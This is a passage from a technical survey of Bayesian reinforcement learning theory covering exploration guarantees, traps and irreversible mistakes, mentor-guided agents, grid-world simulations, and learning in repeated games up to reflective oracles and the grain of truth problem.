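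Inq avoids the Thompson sampler's problem because it never commits to finishing an expedition, but this makes long expeditions extremely rare. For an expedition of m steps, the probability of each action is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), which is 1/252 for six steps, so the chance of selecting the same six-step expedition at all six steps is at most about four in a quadrillion. The theorem also requires a bounded horizon, as with a fixed discount factor, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong optimality is impossible without one.

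### Traps and recoverable environments

Suppose a machine gives the agent a reward of 0.5 per step in its current setting. Another setting either gives a reward of 1 per step or wrecks the machine at once, after which the agent gets no reward whatever it does. The agent can find out which only by changing the setting.

If the agent changes the setting after T of 1,000 steps, it loses 0.5 × T by waiting if the new setting works, and 0.5 × (1,000 − T) from breakage if it doesn't. These two losses add up to 500 for any T, even one chosen at random, so every policy has an expected loss of at least 250 in one of the two environments. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of steps.

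Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's expected total reward, both counted from the first step. A learning guarantee usually requires regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. With the machine, an agent can't achieve this without further information.

Wrecking the machine does not prevent asymptotic optimality, because the gap is zero afterwards, as with the burnt-out lamp. But if the new setting works, an agent that never tries it keeps a gap of 0.5 forever. An asymptotically optimal agent that considers both outcomes possible must therefore try the new setting eventually, however unlikely it thinks success is. If the probability of success is 10 per cent, changing the setting at once earns 100 on average over 1,000 steps, while leaving it alone earns 500.

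A Bayes-optimal agent changes the setting only if it gives success a probability above one half. This threshold is the same for every discount factor, because the damage from a failed change lasts as long as the benefit from a successful one would. With the risky arm, the threshold fell towards zero as the agent became more patient, because trying a bad arm reduced reward for only one step.

To guarantee low regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent can follow the worst possible policy until step t and then switch to the best one, and as t grows, its expected value from step t onward approaches what it would have been if the agent had followed the best policy all along. They also assume that the discount weights stay positive and decrease steadily, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. They prove that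 any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean then has regret that grows more slowly than time.

Recoverability depends on the discounting as well as on the environment. Suppose a mistake is followed by ten steps without reward, in an environment that otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the mistake reduces the value from 1 to 0.35 however late it occurs, so the environment is not recoverable in this sense. If the weight of step t is e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows, and the same delay reduces the value by about 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million. The regret theorem is therefore easiest to apply with a growing horizon, but Inq's guarantee requires a bounded one.

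Low regret does not imply strong optimality. An agent that pulls a worthless arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes ten such pulls in the first 1,000 steps. But these pulls never stop, and the agent's gap rises to at least 1 − γ at each one.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

The machine offers one dangerous choice, whereas Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2020 paper concerns environments in which danger keeps recurring. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation recurs forever and, each time it does, a fixed computable plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Cohen and colleagues also assume "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum. They prove that when a strongly optimal agent acts in such an environment, with probability one every event either happens or stops being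 accessible.

The proof uses the same kind of construction as the impossibility result for deterministic policies. Suppose the agent carries out a plan ten times and then never again, although the situation keeps recurring. Another computable environment is identical until the eleventh execution and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it behaves the same way. In the other environment it passes up the maximum reward infinitely often, so it cannot be strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore carry out the plan an eleventh time, and by the same reasoning it can never stop doing so.

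If each attempt at the plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent. It can avoid destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to try the plan, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents in situations that take up a lasting share of their time.

"Incapacitated" covers some harmless cases, such as an agent whose operators have fenced off every hazard. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose all means of destroying itself without losing much of its ability to act. That is plausible but not part of the proof. The theorem also does not establish how soon either outcome will occur.

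The result depends heavily on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never tested it. An agent that rules out such possibilities in advance doesn't need to jump to find out, but its designer must supply that knowledge through the prior. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable in this light.

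Their conclusion extends to BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which they say all try everything. They list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal; Leike and colleagues had left open whether it is.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. At each step, it either follows the plan it considers best or lets the mentor choose the action. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the environment or how the mentor behaves.

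If Mentee has a bounded horizon and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, then two things provably happen. The probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero, and the value of its policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee may do better than the mentor because it plans with its own model instead of only imitating.

This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee's own plans can still be dangerous. Suppose Mentee thinks the machine's new setting has a 60 per cent chance of working, while the mentor knows it would wreck the machine and never uses it. Mentee's prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so Mentee doesn't take the mentor's caution as evidence of danger. When Mentee next acts on its own judgment, it switches to the new setting and wrecks the machine. The guarantee still holds, because the mentor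 could get no reward from the wrecked machine either.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard that counts such losses. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so wrecking the machine counts against the agent at every later step. The agent acts alone only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar state. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer. In the machine example, it would ask at the first step.

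Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. The agent needs no prior over environments, but it must be able to measure how similar two states are. The main assumption is that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a similarity measure based on size alone would mislead the agent. The mentor's policy must also belong to a class simple enough to learn.

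The number of questions depends strongly on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. It grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the agent will do better than a poor mentor. Plaut and colleagues report that Vanessa Kosoy obtained a stronger result in 2019 for finitely many states and hypotheses. Her agent approaches optimal reward even with a suboptimal mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

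### Simulations in small grid worlds

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a browser-based simulator for comparing approximate versions of these agents. The standard test was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid with one reward dispenser. The agent could sense only whether each neighboring tile was a wall (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). It lost 1 point for each move and 10 for hitting a wall. The dispenser gave 100 points with probability 0.75, so an agent that stayed there received an average of 75 points per step.

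Thompson sampling did not find the dispenser in the first 50 steps of any of its 50 runs, and it took much longer to earn rewards than an approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent. Aslanides attributed this to its tendency to commit to irrelevant or poor policies. Thompson sampling still did better than a standard learner that explored by acting at random.

In other experiments, the agent's behavior depended on its model and its definition of curiosity. A Bayesian agent that treated each tile as a separate unknown kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser, and earned less reward than one with more prior knowledge. Agents that sought improbable observations got stuck watching a source of random noise, but an agent that sought information gain explored normally, because the noise did not change its beliefs about the environment.

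In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used the simulator to test Inq, with 50 runs per agent and a planning horizon of six steps. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. When the Thompson sampler drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser more than six steps away, its planner found no reward within the horizon, so the agent moved at random.

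In their 2020 tests, Cohen and colleagues added traps to a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps, while the other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. This is good evidence that a mentor can help without being skilled at the task, but this mentor knew where all the traps were.

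### Choosing between the prior, exploration and safety

The machine shows what a designer gains and gives up with each approach. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps.

| Agent | If the new setting works | If it wrecks the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, gives success 10 per cent | 500 | 500 |
| Bayes-optimal, gives success 60 per cent | 1,000 | 0 |
| Explorer that changes the setting at once | 1,000 | 0 |
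| Copies a mentor who knows the machine | 1,000 | 500 |
| Copies a mentor who never changes settings | 500 | 500 |

Acting optimally on the prior makes sense if the designer has good reason to trust it, because the agent may never correct the prior's errors. If the agent can recover from mistakes, extra exploration takes time and sacrifices some reward, and Thompson sampling offers a guarantee that does not depend on the prior's exact weights. BayesExp or Inq would be a better choice if the agent must also predict the results of actions it does not normally take.

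If mistakes may be permanent, someone has to know which actions are dangerous before the agent tries them. A mentor can supply this knowledge, but an agent that only copies a mentor will miss the opportunities the mentor misses. Like the cautious Bayesian agent, it will leave its model of the machine's other setting untested unless it has another source of evidence.

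## Several learners predicting one another

Unlike the machine in the last example, whose two settings stayed the same, an opponent who is also learning changes while the agent studies them. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and loses a dollar to him if they differ. Suppose Ann notices that Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time, so she starts showing heads more often. Bob notices this and switches to tails. Ann's estimate was accurate when she made it, but it became false because she acted on it. If she models Bob as a coin with a fixed bias, the bias she is estimating changes as she learns it.

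Kalai and Lehrer avoided this problem in 1993 by changing what players learn. In their model, Ann has beliefs about Bob's whole strategy, not just his next action. His strategy might be to show the opposite of what Ann has shown most often, or to update a certain prior by Bayes' rule and maximize discounted winnings. Bob's strategy already contains his learning rule, so it stays fixed even while his behavior changes. To Ann, he is therefore an ordinary subjective environment with a long memory, and the merging theorem applies.

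The difficulty then lies in the prior, because Ann's prior must allow for the strategy Bob actually uses, and that strategy depends on what Bob believes about Ann.

### From merging to equilibrium

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players repeat the same game forever, and each maximizes expected discounted payoff. They know their own payoffs, see every past action and believe that the others randomize independently of one another. They need not know the others' payoffs or believe that the others are rational. Each player's belief must also satisfy absolute continuity.

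In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. By the theorem, for any ε above zero, with probability one there is a time after which the probabilities of all future play stay within ε of those in some ε-Nash equilibrium.

The proof first uses merging to show that optimizing players come close to a subjective equilibrium, then deals with any remaining off-path errors. Suppose for now that on-path beliefs are exactly right. Ann may still be wrong about what Bob would do if she departed from her strategy. The proof changes Bob's strategy so that he would do what Ann expects, but only after histories that a departure by Ann alone could produce. It changes Ann's strategy in the same way to fit Bob's beliefs. These histories never arise, so actual play stays the same. Departures would now have the results the players expected, and neither player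 thought a departure worthwhile, so the altered strategies are a Nash equilibrium. In the example of the two petrol stations, a price cut really would start a price war under the altered strategies.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a version of the argument for beliefs that are only nearly right. In a game of finite length, an approximate subjective equilibrium with a small enough error must have play close to that of some Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of approximate subjective equilibria whose errors shrink to zero but whose play stays some distance from that of every Nash equilibrium. A subsequence would converge to an exact subjective equilibrium, and the alteration just described would turn it into a Nash equilibrium with the same play, which is a contradiction. The result extends to endless games with discounting,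 because payoffs far in the future hardly matter.

The alteration also shows why the model's assumptions are necessary. If a third player, Carol, saw only total sales, she might not be able to tell whether Ann or Bob had departed. Ann and Bob might then expect different responses from her, and no single strategy for Carol could match both beliefs. Without independence, Ann might believe that Bob and Carol would respond to a departure by both going left or both going right, with equal probability, which no pair of independent strategies can produce.

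The proof fails when players do not know their own payoffs, because it can change the other players' strategies but not the game. Suppose Ann is stuck on the safe action of the earlier bandit problem and earns 0.5, although the risky action would earn her 1 whatever Bob does. She is in a subjective equilibrium, but no change to Bob's strategy would lower the risky action's payoff, so her play is not close to any ε-Nash equilibrium with a small ε.

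The theorem is about equilibria of the whole repeated game, which can differ from those of a single round. It also does not imply that play settles down. Levy (2015) points out in *Limits to Rational Learning* that players may keep rotating among several equilibria.

### Cooperation and defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more in any one round, whatever the other player does, but in a repeated game each player can respond to the other's defection.

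A trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Ann assigns probability 1/2 to Bob following this strategy, in which case he will cooperate forever if she does. She also considers versions that start defecting after t rounds even if nobody has defected, and assigns each a probability of (1/3)^(t+1), for t = 0, 1, 2, .... These probabilities sum to the remaining 1/2.

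Each cooperative round rules out one version. After n such rounds, Ann's belief in endless cooperation is

(1/2) / [1/2 + (1/2) · (1/3)ⁿ] = 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 1)

| Cooperative rounds so far | Belief in endless cooperation | Chance that Bob defects next | Cooperating is best if the discount factor exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 9/10 | 1/15 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 27/28 | 1/42 | 0.34 |

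If Ann and Bob both have this prior and a discount factor of 0.9, both cooperate in every round. Each comes to predict correctly, and with near certainty, that the other will keep cooperating.

If Bob's discount factor is 0.45, he expects 2.1 from defecting at once and 2 from the trigger strategy, so he defects in the first round. Ann cooperates in that round, and both defect from the second round on. Ann now knows Bob's strategy, because only one strategy on her list defects in the first round. Bob has learned only that Ann did not plan to defect in the first round. He believes with probability 3/4 that she had been willing to cooperate forever, and this never changes. She was in fact willing, so cooperating would have been worth 3 to him, while defecting was worth 2.65. The theorem still holds, because endless defection is a Nash equilibrium from the second round on.

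The example works because every best reply is on the list. Once someone defects, all the strategies defect forever, so a player only has to decide how long to cooperate. Wyeth and colleagues note that this is true whatever weights the players give to these strategies. Such a list is hard to find for most games.

### Teaching as well as learning

A player who knows that others are learning can try to influence what they learn. In the game of chicken, each of two players either insists or yields. Suppose each earns 2 if both yield and loses 1 if both insist. If only one insists, that player earns 3 and the other earns 1. In a single round, insisting is the better choice if the other player's chance of insisting is below one third.

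Suppose Bob is myopic and assumes that Ann insists with a fixed, unknown probability each round. His prior is equivalent to having seen her insist once in six rounds, so he starts by insisting. If Ann is also myopic and expects him to insist, she yields. Bob then becomes more confident that she will yield, so he keeps insisting and she earns 1 per round forever.

Ann can do better if she knows how Bob learns. If she insists in the first two rounds, his estimate that she will insist rises from 1/6 to 2/7 and then to 3/8, so he yields from the third round on. Ann loses 1 in each of the first two rounds and earns 3 in every later one. With discount factor γ, this plan is worth 4γ² − 1, which exceeds 1 if γ is above about 0.71.

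Kalai and Lehrer's players consider how their own actions will change the other player's behavior, because they choose a best reply to a whole strategy. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) shows by a counterexample that in many classes of games, players have no incentive to learn myopically when their opponents do.

If both players try to teach, they can lose a lot while learning. Suppose Ann plans to insist for up to ten rounds and Bob for up to six, and each will keep insisting if the other gives in first. Both lose 1 in each of the first six rounds, and then Bob gives in. He never learns that Ann would have given in four rounds later. The convergence theorem sets no limit on such losses.

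### Play that stays away from exact equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also approach exact Nash equilibria. Levy gives a six-player game in which play does not, even though every player's belief contains a grain of truth.

In most rounds of this game, all six players choose the action L. In occasional special rounds, a player called C chooses R, but the others wrongly think there is a small probability of L. On the n-th special round, this probability is δ³, where δ is a small number that shrinks as n grows. Four of the players then randomize between L and R. Choosing R pays them nothing, while the expected payoff from L is

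(believed chance that C chooses L) − (x₁ − 1/2) · (x₂ − 1/2) · (x₃ − 1/2)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the probabilities with which the other three choose L. If all four choose L with probability 1/2 + δ, this payoff is δ³ − δ³ = 0, so they are willing to randomize in this way. If they knew that C was certain to choose R, they would expect to lose δ³ from L and would avoid it. An error of only 0.001 about C can therefore support a departure of 0.1 from even odds.

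Levy makes δ shrink at a rate for which the sum of δ³ over all special rounds is finite but the sum of δ² is infinite, for example in proportion to 1/√n. The errors about C are then small enough in total for a grain of truth, but the departures from even odds are large enough to remain detectable over the whole future, much like the forecaster's errors of 2/√m in QuantEcon's example. Long runs of L between the special rounds prevent players from using threats or promises to link one special round to the next. Every exact equilibrium assigns probability zero to some event that is certain in actual play.

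This matters little in practice to a player who discounts the future, since play does approach the set of exact equilibria over any fixed number of rounds. Levy also describes the payoffs as highly non-generic, meaning the example depends on their exact values. It was left open whether the same thing can happen in typical games or with only two players.

### Nachbar's conflict between learning and optimizing

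A more serious problem is whether players can have suitable beliefs at all. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies and each thinks the other is a coin with an unknown, fixed bias. If their priors cover every bias, each could learn to predict any such coin. But Ann shows heads whenever she thinks Bob is more likely to show heads, and tails otherwise, so she doesn't behave like a coin with a fixed bias, and neither does Bob. Each wrongly believes the other is following a simpler kind of strategy than their own.

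Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that this happens in many games. If players optimize and their beliefs are diverse enough, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. A more general version appears in Nachbar (2005), *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. It considers a set of strategies for each player, which one can think of as those the opponent considers possible, and three conditions on these sets:

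- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to forecast the other's next action, except perhaps on a vanishing share of rounds.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a strategy that is nearly optimal given that player's belief.
- Caution and symmetry: the sets include simple variations on their own members. For each strategy that randomizes, there must be a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the original gives at least some fixed probability. If one player has a deterministic strategy, the other must have one that follows the same rule with the actions relabeled.

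Many natural sets of strategies satisfy caution and symmetry. Two examples are the set of all strategies that look back at most ten rounds and the set of all strategies that a program with a source of random numbers can carry out.

In matching pennies, no sets meet all three conditions. For any deterministic strategy in Ann's set, caution and symmetry imply that Bob's set contains a strategy that computes the next move of Ann's strategy and plays the opposite. Nachbar calls this an "evil twin". If Bob used it, Ann would learn to predict him, by learnability. She would then see that her strategy would lose nearly every round, although she could break even by tossing a fair coin. So no deterministic strategy in her set is close to optimal after every history that she considers possible.

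Randomizing does not help. If a randomizing strategy is nearly optimal, a deterministic strategy that uses only its more likely actions cannot be much worse. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and each of these actions has a probability of at least one half. If the randomizing strategy's total discounted payoff is within 0.001 of optimal, the deterministic strategy's is within 0.02. But against an evil twin whom Ann has learned to predict, the deterministic strategy falls about 10 short of optimal, so the randomizing strategy cannot be nearly optimal either.

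The theorem holds for every discount factor below one and covers all games in which a player can guarantee a higher expected payoff by randomizing than by any fixed action. These games include rock-paper-scissors and many games in which players want to coordinate. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better in each round whatever the other player does.

Successful learning is still possible under the theorem. Two players who use Nash equilibrium strategies and know it satisfy learnability and consistency, but their sets have only one member each and so usually violate caution and symmetry. Nachbar argues that players can learn and optimize at once only if their beliefs have some of the equilibrium built into them. One can dispute whether a sensible player would include every relabeled strategy, since the condition ignores payoffs, and Nachbar accepts that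 a better theory of belief would take them into account. The theorem also does not apply to some large sets, such as the one Leike constructs with reflective oracles, in which some randomizing strategies have no deterministic variation of the required kind.

### Foster and Young's argument from uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), reach a stronger conclusion for games like matching pennies. They put no restrictions on the players' priors or on how players learn from past play, but they assume that players do not know each other's exact payoffs.

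In their example, the players win prizes instead of a dollar. If both show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. If Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails, she buys him a coke, and if Ann shows tails and Bob shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Each player has fixed tastes that the other doesn't know. For now, suppose both care only about the current round.

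If both players forecast well in some round, both must be randomizing. Suppose Ann were certain to show heads. Bob would forecast this and show tails. Ann would forecast his tails and want to show tails too, which contradicts the assumption that she was certain to show heads. Every other case in which one of them is predictable leads to a similar contradiction.

But a player who maximizes exactly will randomize only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Suppose Bob values a coke at 0.9 and chips at 1.1, and loses 1 whenever he has to buy a prize. If he thinks Ann will show heads with probability p, then

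- showing heads is worth 1.1(1 − p) − p
- showing tails is worth 0.9p − (1 − p)

These are equal only if p is exactly 0.525. At p = 0.52, Bob shows heads for certain.

Bob's forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and the history of play. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so at most that many possible forecasts. Across all rounds, the possible forecasts form a countable list. Bob's tastes do not affect this list, since Ann's behavior cannot depend on tastes she does not know. If his tastes come from a continuous range, the forecast that would make him indifferent has zero probability of being on the list. So, with probability one, Bob never randomizes, and in every round at least one of the players forecasts badly.

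The argument is harder when players care about the future, because they may follow complicated patterns that are predictable for a while. Foster and Young assume that the payoffs are close to those of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can then secure about zero by tossing a fair coin in every round. If both forecast well, neither can expect to earn much more than that. But if Ann's next action were predictable, Bob could exceed this limit by winning that round and tossing fair coins from then on.

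Both players must therefore randomize for many rounds in a row. During those rounds, Ann must be indifferent between always showing heads and always showing tails. Foster and Young show that if the run is long enough, any increase in the value she gets from showing heads makes always showing heads more attractive relative to always showing tails. With her other tastes held fixed, at most one value can therefore make her indifferent, and the probability that she has that value is zero.

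The theorem covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium gives each action positive probability. For almost every small random change to the payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of the player's forecasts does not go to zero. Play also fails to approach Nash equilibrium. If the random changes come from a normal distribution, the same failure has positive probability in any finite game, because the changes may turn the game into one like matching pennies.

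This does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but it implies that absolute continuity fails in these cases. Kalai and Lehrer also showed that players with a finite list of possible payoffs can come to play approximately as if they knew one another's payoffs, if they start in an equilibrium of the game with unknown payoffs. With a finite list, each actual opponent has positive prior probability, which is not true when payoffs come from a continuous range. Ann may then be right that Bob would show heads next under half of the payoffs he might have, but the actual Bob is certain to show one particular side, so her forecast of one half is wrong by one half.

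Players who forecast from past frequencies, a rule known as fictitious play, never learn to predict each other in this game. Their long-run shares of heads and tails still approach the equilibrium probabilities, so someone who checked only these averages might conclude that both players had learned to play the equilibrium.

### Relaxing the conditions on beliefs and choices

Nachbar's evil twin makes more sense in matching pennies than in a game where both players want to coordinate. In Sandroni's earlier game, each player gets 2 if they match on the good action and 1 if they match on the poor one. An evil twin always chooses differently from Ann, so it gets nothing. If Bob could predict Ann and wanted to maximize his own payoff, he would never do this.

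Norman therefore argues that it is enough for the players' beliefs to let them learn the play that results when both choose nearly optimal strategies, even if Ann can't learn every strategy in Bob's set. Norman calls this condition "optimizing learnability" and proves that, together with consistency, it makes near-term forecasts and play approach those of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The conflict Nachbar found remains if an opponent can harm a player while acting optimally. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius". The table gives the payoffs that determine whether each impossibility result applies.

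| Payoff to Ann | Matching pennies | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed action, if Bob tries to harm her | −1 | 0 |
| Most she can secure by randomizing | 0 | 2/3 |
| Best fixed action, if Bob replies in his own interest | −1 | 2 |

Nachbar's theorem applies when the first number is below the second, which is true of both games. Norman's version of the impossibility result requires the players to be impatient enough and the third number to be below the second, which is true only of matching pennies. For more patient players, Norman proves a conflict only when all nearly optimal strategies give every action positive probability.

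Norman also constructs beliefs that work in coordination games. Suppose each player knows a limit on how many recent rounds the other's strategy can depend on, and spreads belief evenly over all strategies within that limit. If the limit is large enough, these include nearly optimal strategies that eventually lead the players to randomize until they happen to coordinate and then repeat the action that worked. The players learn to predict this play. They would do badly on histories in which they never coordinated, but such histories have probability zero under these strategies. The players must know the limit, because otherwise strategies that agree closely now could differ widely later.

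Other replies relax the players' rationality. In Norman (2012), *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity*, players start without a grain of truth but have an arbitrarily small probability of revising beliefs that perform badly, which Bayes' rule does not allow. Play then converges in probability to a Nash equilibrium. The chance that play is far from equilibrium at a given time goes to zero, but departures may never stop.

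Noguchi instead lets players optimize approximately, with choice probabilities that vary smoothly as expected payoffs change. At p = 0.52, Bob would lose only 0.01 by tossing a fair coin, so a nearly optimal strategy can randomize there, whereas Foster and Young's proof requires him to be exactly indifferent before he randomizes. As Norman recounts, Noguchi showed in 2015 that some priors then lead players to approximate Nash equilibrium, under a further condition on the complexity of strategies. But one must choose these priors carefully, so that each player expects from the start that the other will search for hypotheses, test them statistically and replace those that fail.

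## Building a prior that includes agents like oneself

Norman and Noguchi make learning possible by relaxing what players must be able to learn, or how exactly they must optimize. Another approach is to keep Bayesian updating and optimization exact, and look for a prior that covers players who do the same. Suppose Ann's prior over Bob's policies and Bob's prior over Ann's both cover the same class, and each plays a best response to their own prior. If both best responses are in the class, each player has given positive weight to the other's actual policy, so Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem applies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains these best responses.

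Wyeth and colleagues point out that a class containing only the strategies of a Nash equilibrium is a small solution, but then the players have nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight.

The list of trigger strategies for the prisoner's dilemma lies between these extremes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that the list no longer contains every best response once tit-for-tat is added. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose Ann defected in the first round while Bob cooperated, and she now thinks he is equally likely to be following tit-for-tat or the trigger strategy that cooperates until someone defects. With the earlier payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, her best plan is to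 cooperate in the next two rounds and see whether Bob forgives her in the second. No strategy on the list matches this plan, because a trigger strategy would never cooperate again, and tit-for-tat would defect in the second of those rounds, copying Bob's defection in the one before.

Adding the missing strategy to the list does not always solve the problem. Once Bob's prior includes Ann's new strategy, his beliefs change, and so may his best response. If his new best response is missing from Ann's list, she must add it, which changes her beliefs and may change her best response again. A solution requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

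### Why computable policies are not enough

The class of all computable policies seems a natural candidate, but a program that predicts an opponent by simulation may never finish. If Ann's program predicts Bob by running his program, and Bob's program predicts Ann by running hers, each run starts another and neither program ever chooses an action. Ann could stop the chain after ten levels and guess, but her answer would then be right only for an opponent who stops one level sooner.

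A Bayesian player avoids this regress by averaging over all the programs Bob might be running, but no program can compute that average. Suppose a program could compute a mixture that gives every computable policy positive weight. A second program could then run the first and always take the action with lower probability under the mixture. The second program is a computable policy with positive weight, so by the earlier bound the mixture can mispredict it only a limited number of times. But the mixture mispredicts it at every step, which is a contradiction.

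A best response to the mixture need not be computable either. Leike and colleagues say this is typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. For example, AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses leave out environments that contain another AIXI.

### An oracle for programs that use the same oracle

Computer scientists study problems of this kind by giving programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A standard oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. Questions about programs that use it require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy in 2015 with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

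Each question to the oracle is whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

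- If 1 − q is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and the program never outputs 1, a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and the program always outputs 1, again a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly one half, the oracle may randomize, and q = 1/2 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question at random, yes or no with equal probability. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

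Some programs run forever without producing an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must treat it as outputting 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 with the remaining probability. This gives every program output probabilities that sum to 1, which Wyeth and colleagues call its completion.

Ann's program can now find out what Bob's program is likely to do without running it. Its first query is whether Bob will show heads with probability above 1/2. If the answer is yes, the next query is about 3/4, and if no, about 1/4. Each query halves the range, so twenty queries give his probability to within one in a million. Bob's program can do the same with Ann's, and both programs finish running.

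### A class that contains its own best responses

The solution uses the class of all policies that a program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every ordinary computable policy. Because the oracle completes programs that may not halt, every program defines a policy. A list of all programs therefore covers the whole class, and a prior can give each policy positive weight.

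The mixture of these policies must also belong to the class. If a program can compute the prior weights and they sum to one, this is straightforward, because the program can use the oracle to look up each policy's probabilities and average them. It is harder with weights based on program length, like AIXI's, which a program can only approximate from below and which sum to less than one. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that asks the oracle about its own completed probabilities and uses the answers to calculate its next ones. The result is a policy ζ in the class that satisfies

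ζ(actions | observations) ≥ w(π) · π(actions | observations)

for every policy π in the class, where w(π) is positive. They say that ζ "dominates" the class. If Ann predicts Bob with ζ, the ratio R of truth to belief never exceeds 1/w(π), where π is Bob's policy, so her beliefs strongly merge with the truth.

Finally, the best response to this mixture must belong to the class. The oracle lets a program estimate the value of each action as precisely as desired. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no finite precision will reveal the tie, and a program that waits for a difference will wait forever. The solution is to construct an auxiliary program that outputs "left" with probability

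1/2 · [1 + V(left) − V(right)]

and to ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the player goes left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, but either action is optimal. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs.

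The best response to a belief over the class is therefore in the class, which solves the problem. The solution often depends on randomizing. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal policies always exist but typically lie outside the class.

The same method yields an equilibrium if players know one another's programs. In any computable game, there is a set of programs that each use the oracle to find their best response to the others. Each program is optimal even after histories that never arise in play.

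### Known games and unknown games

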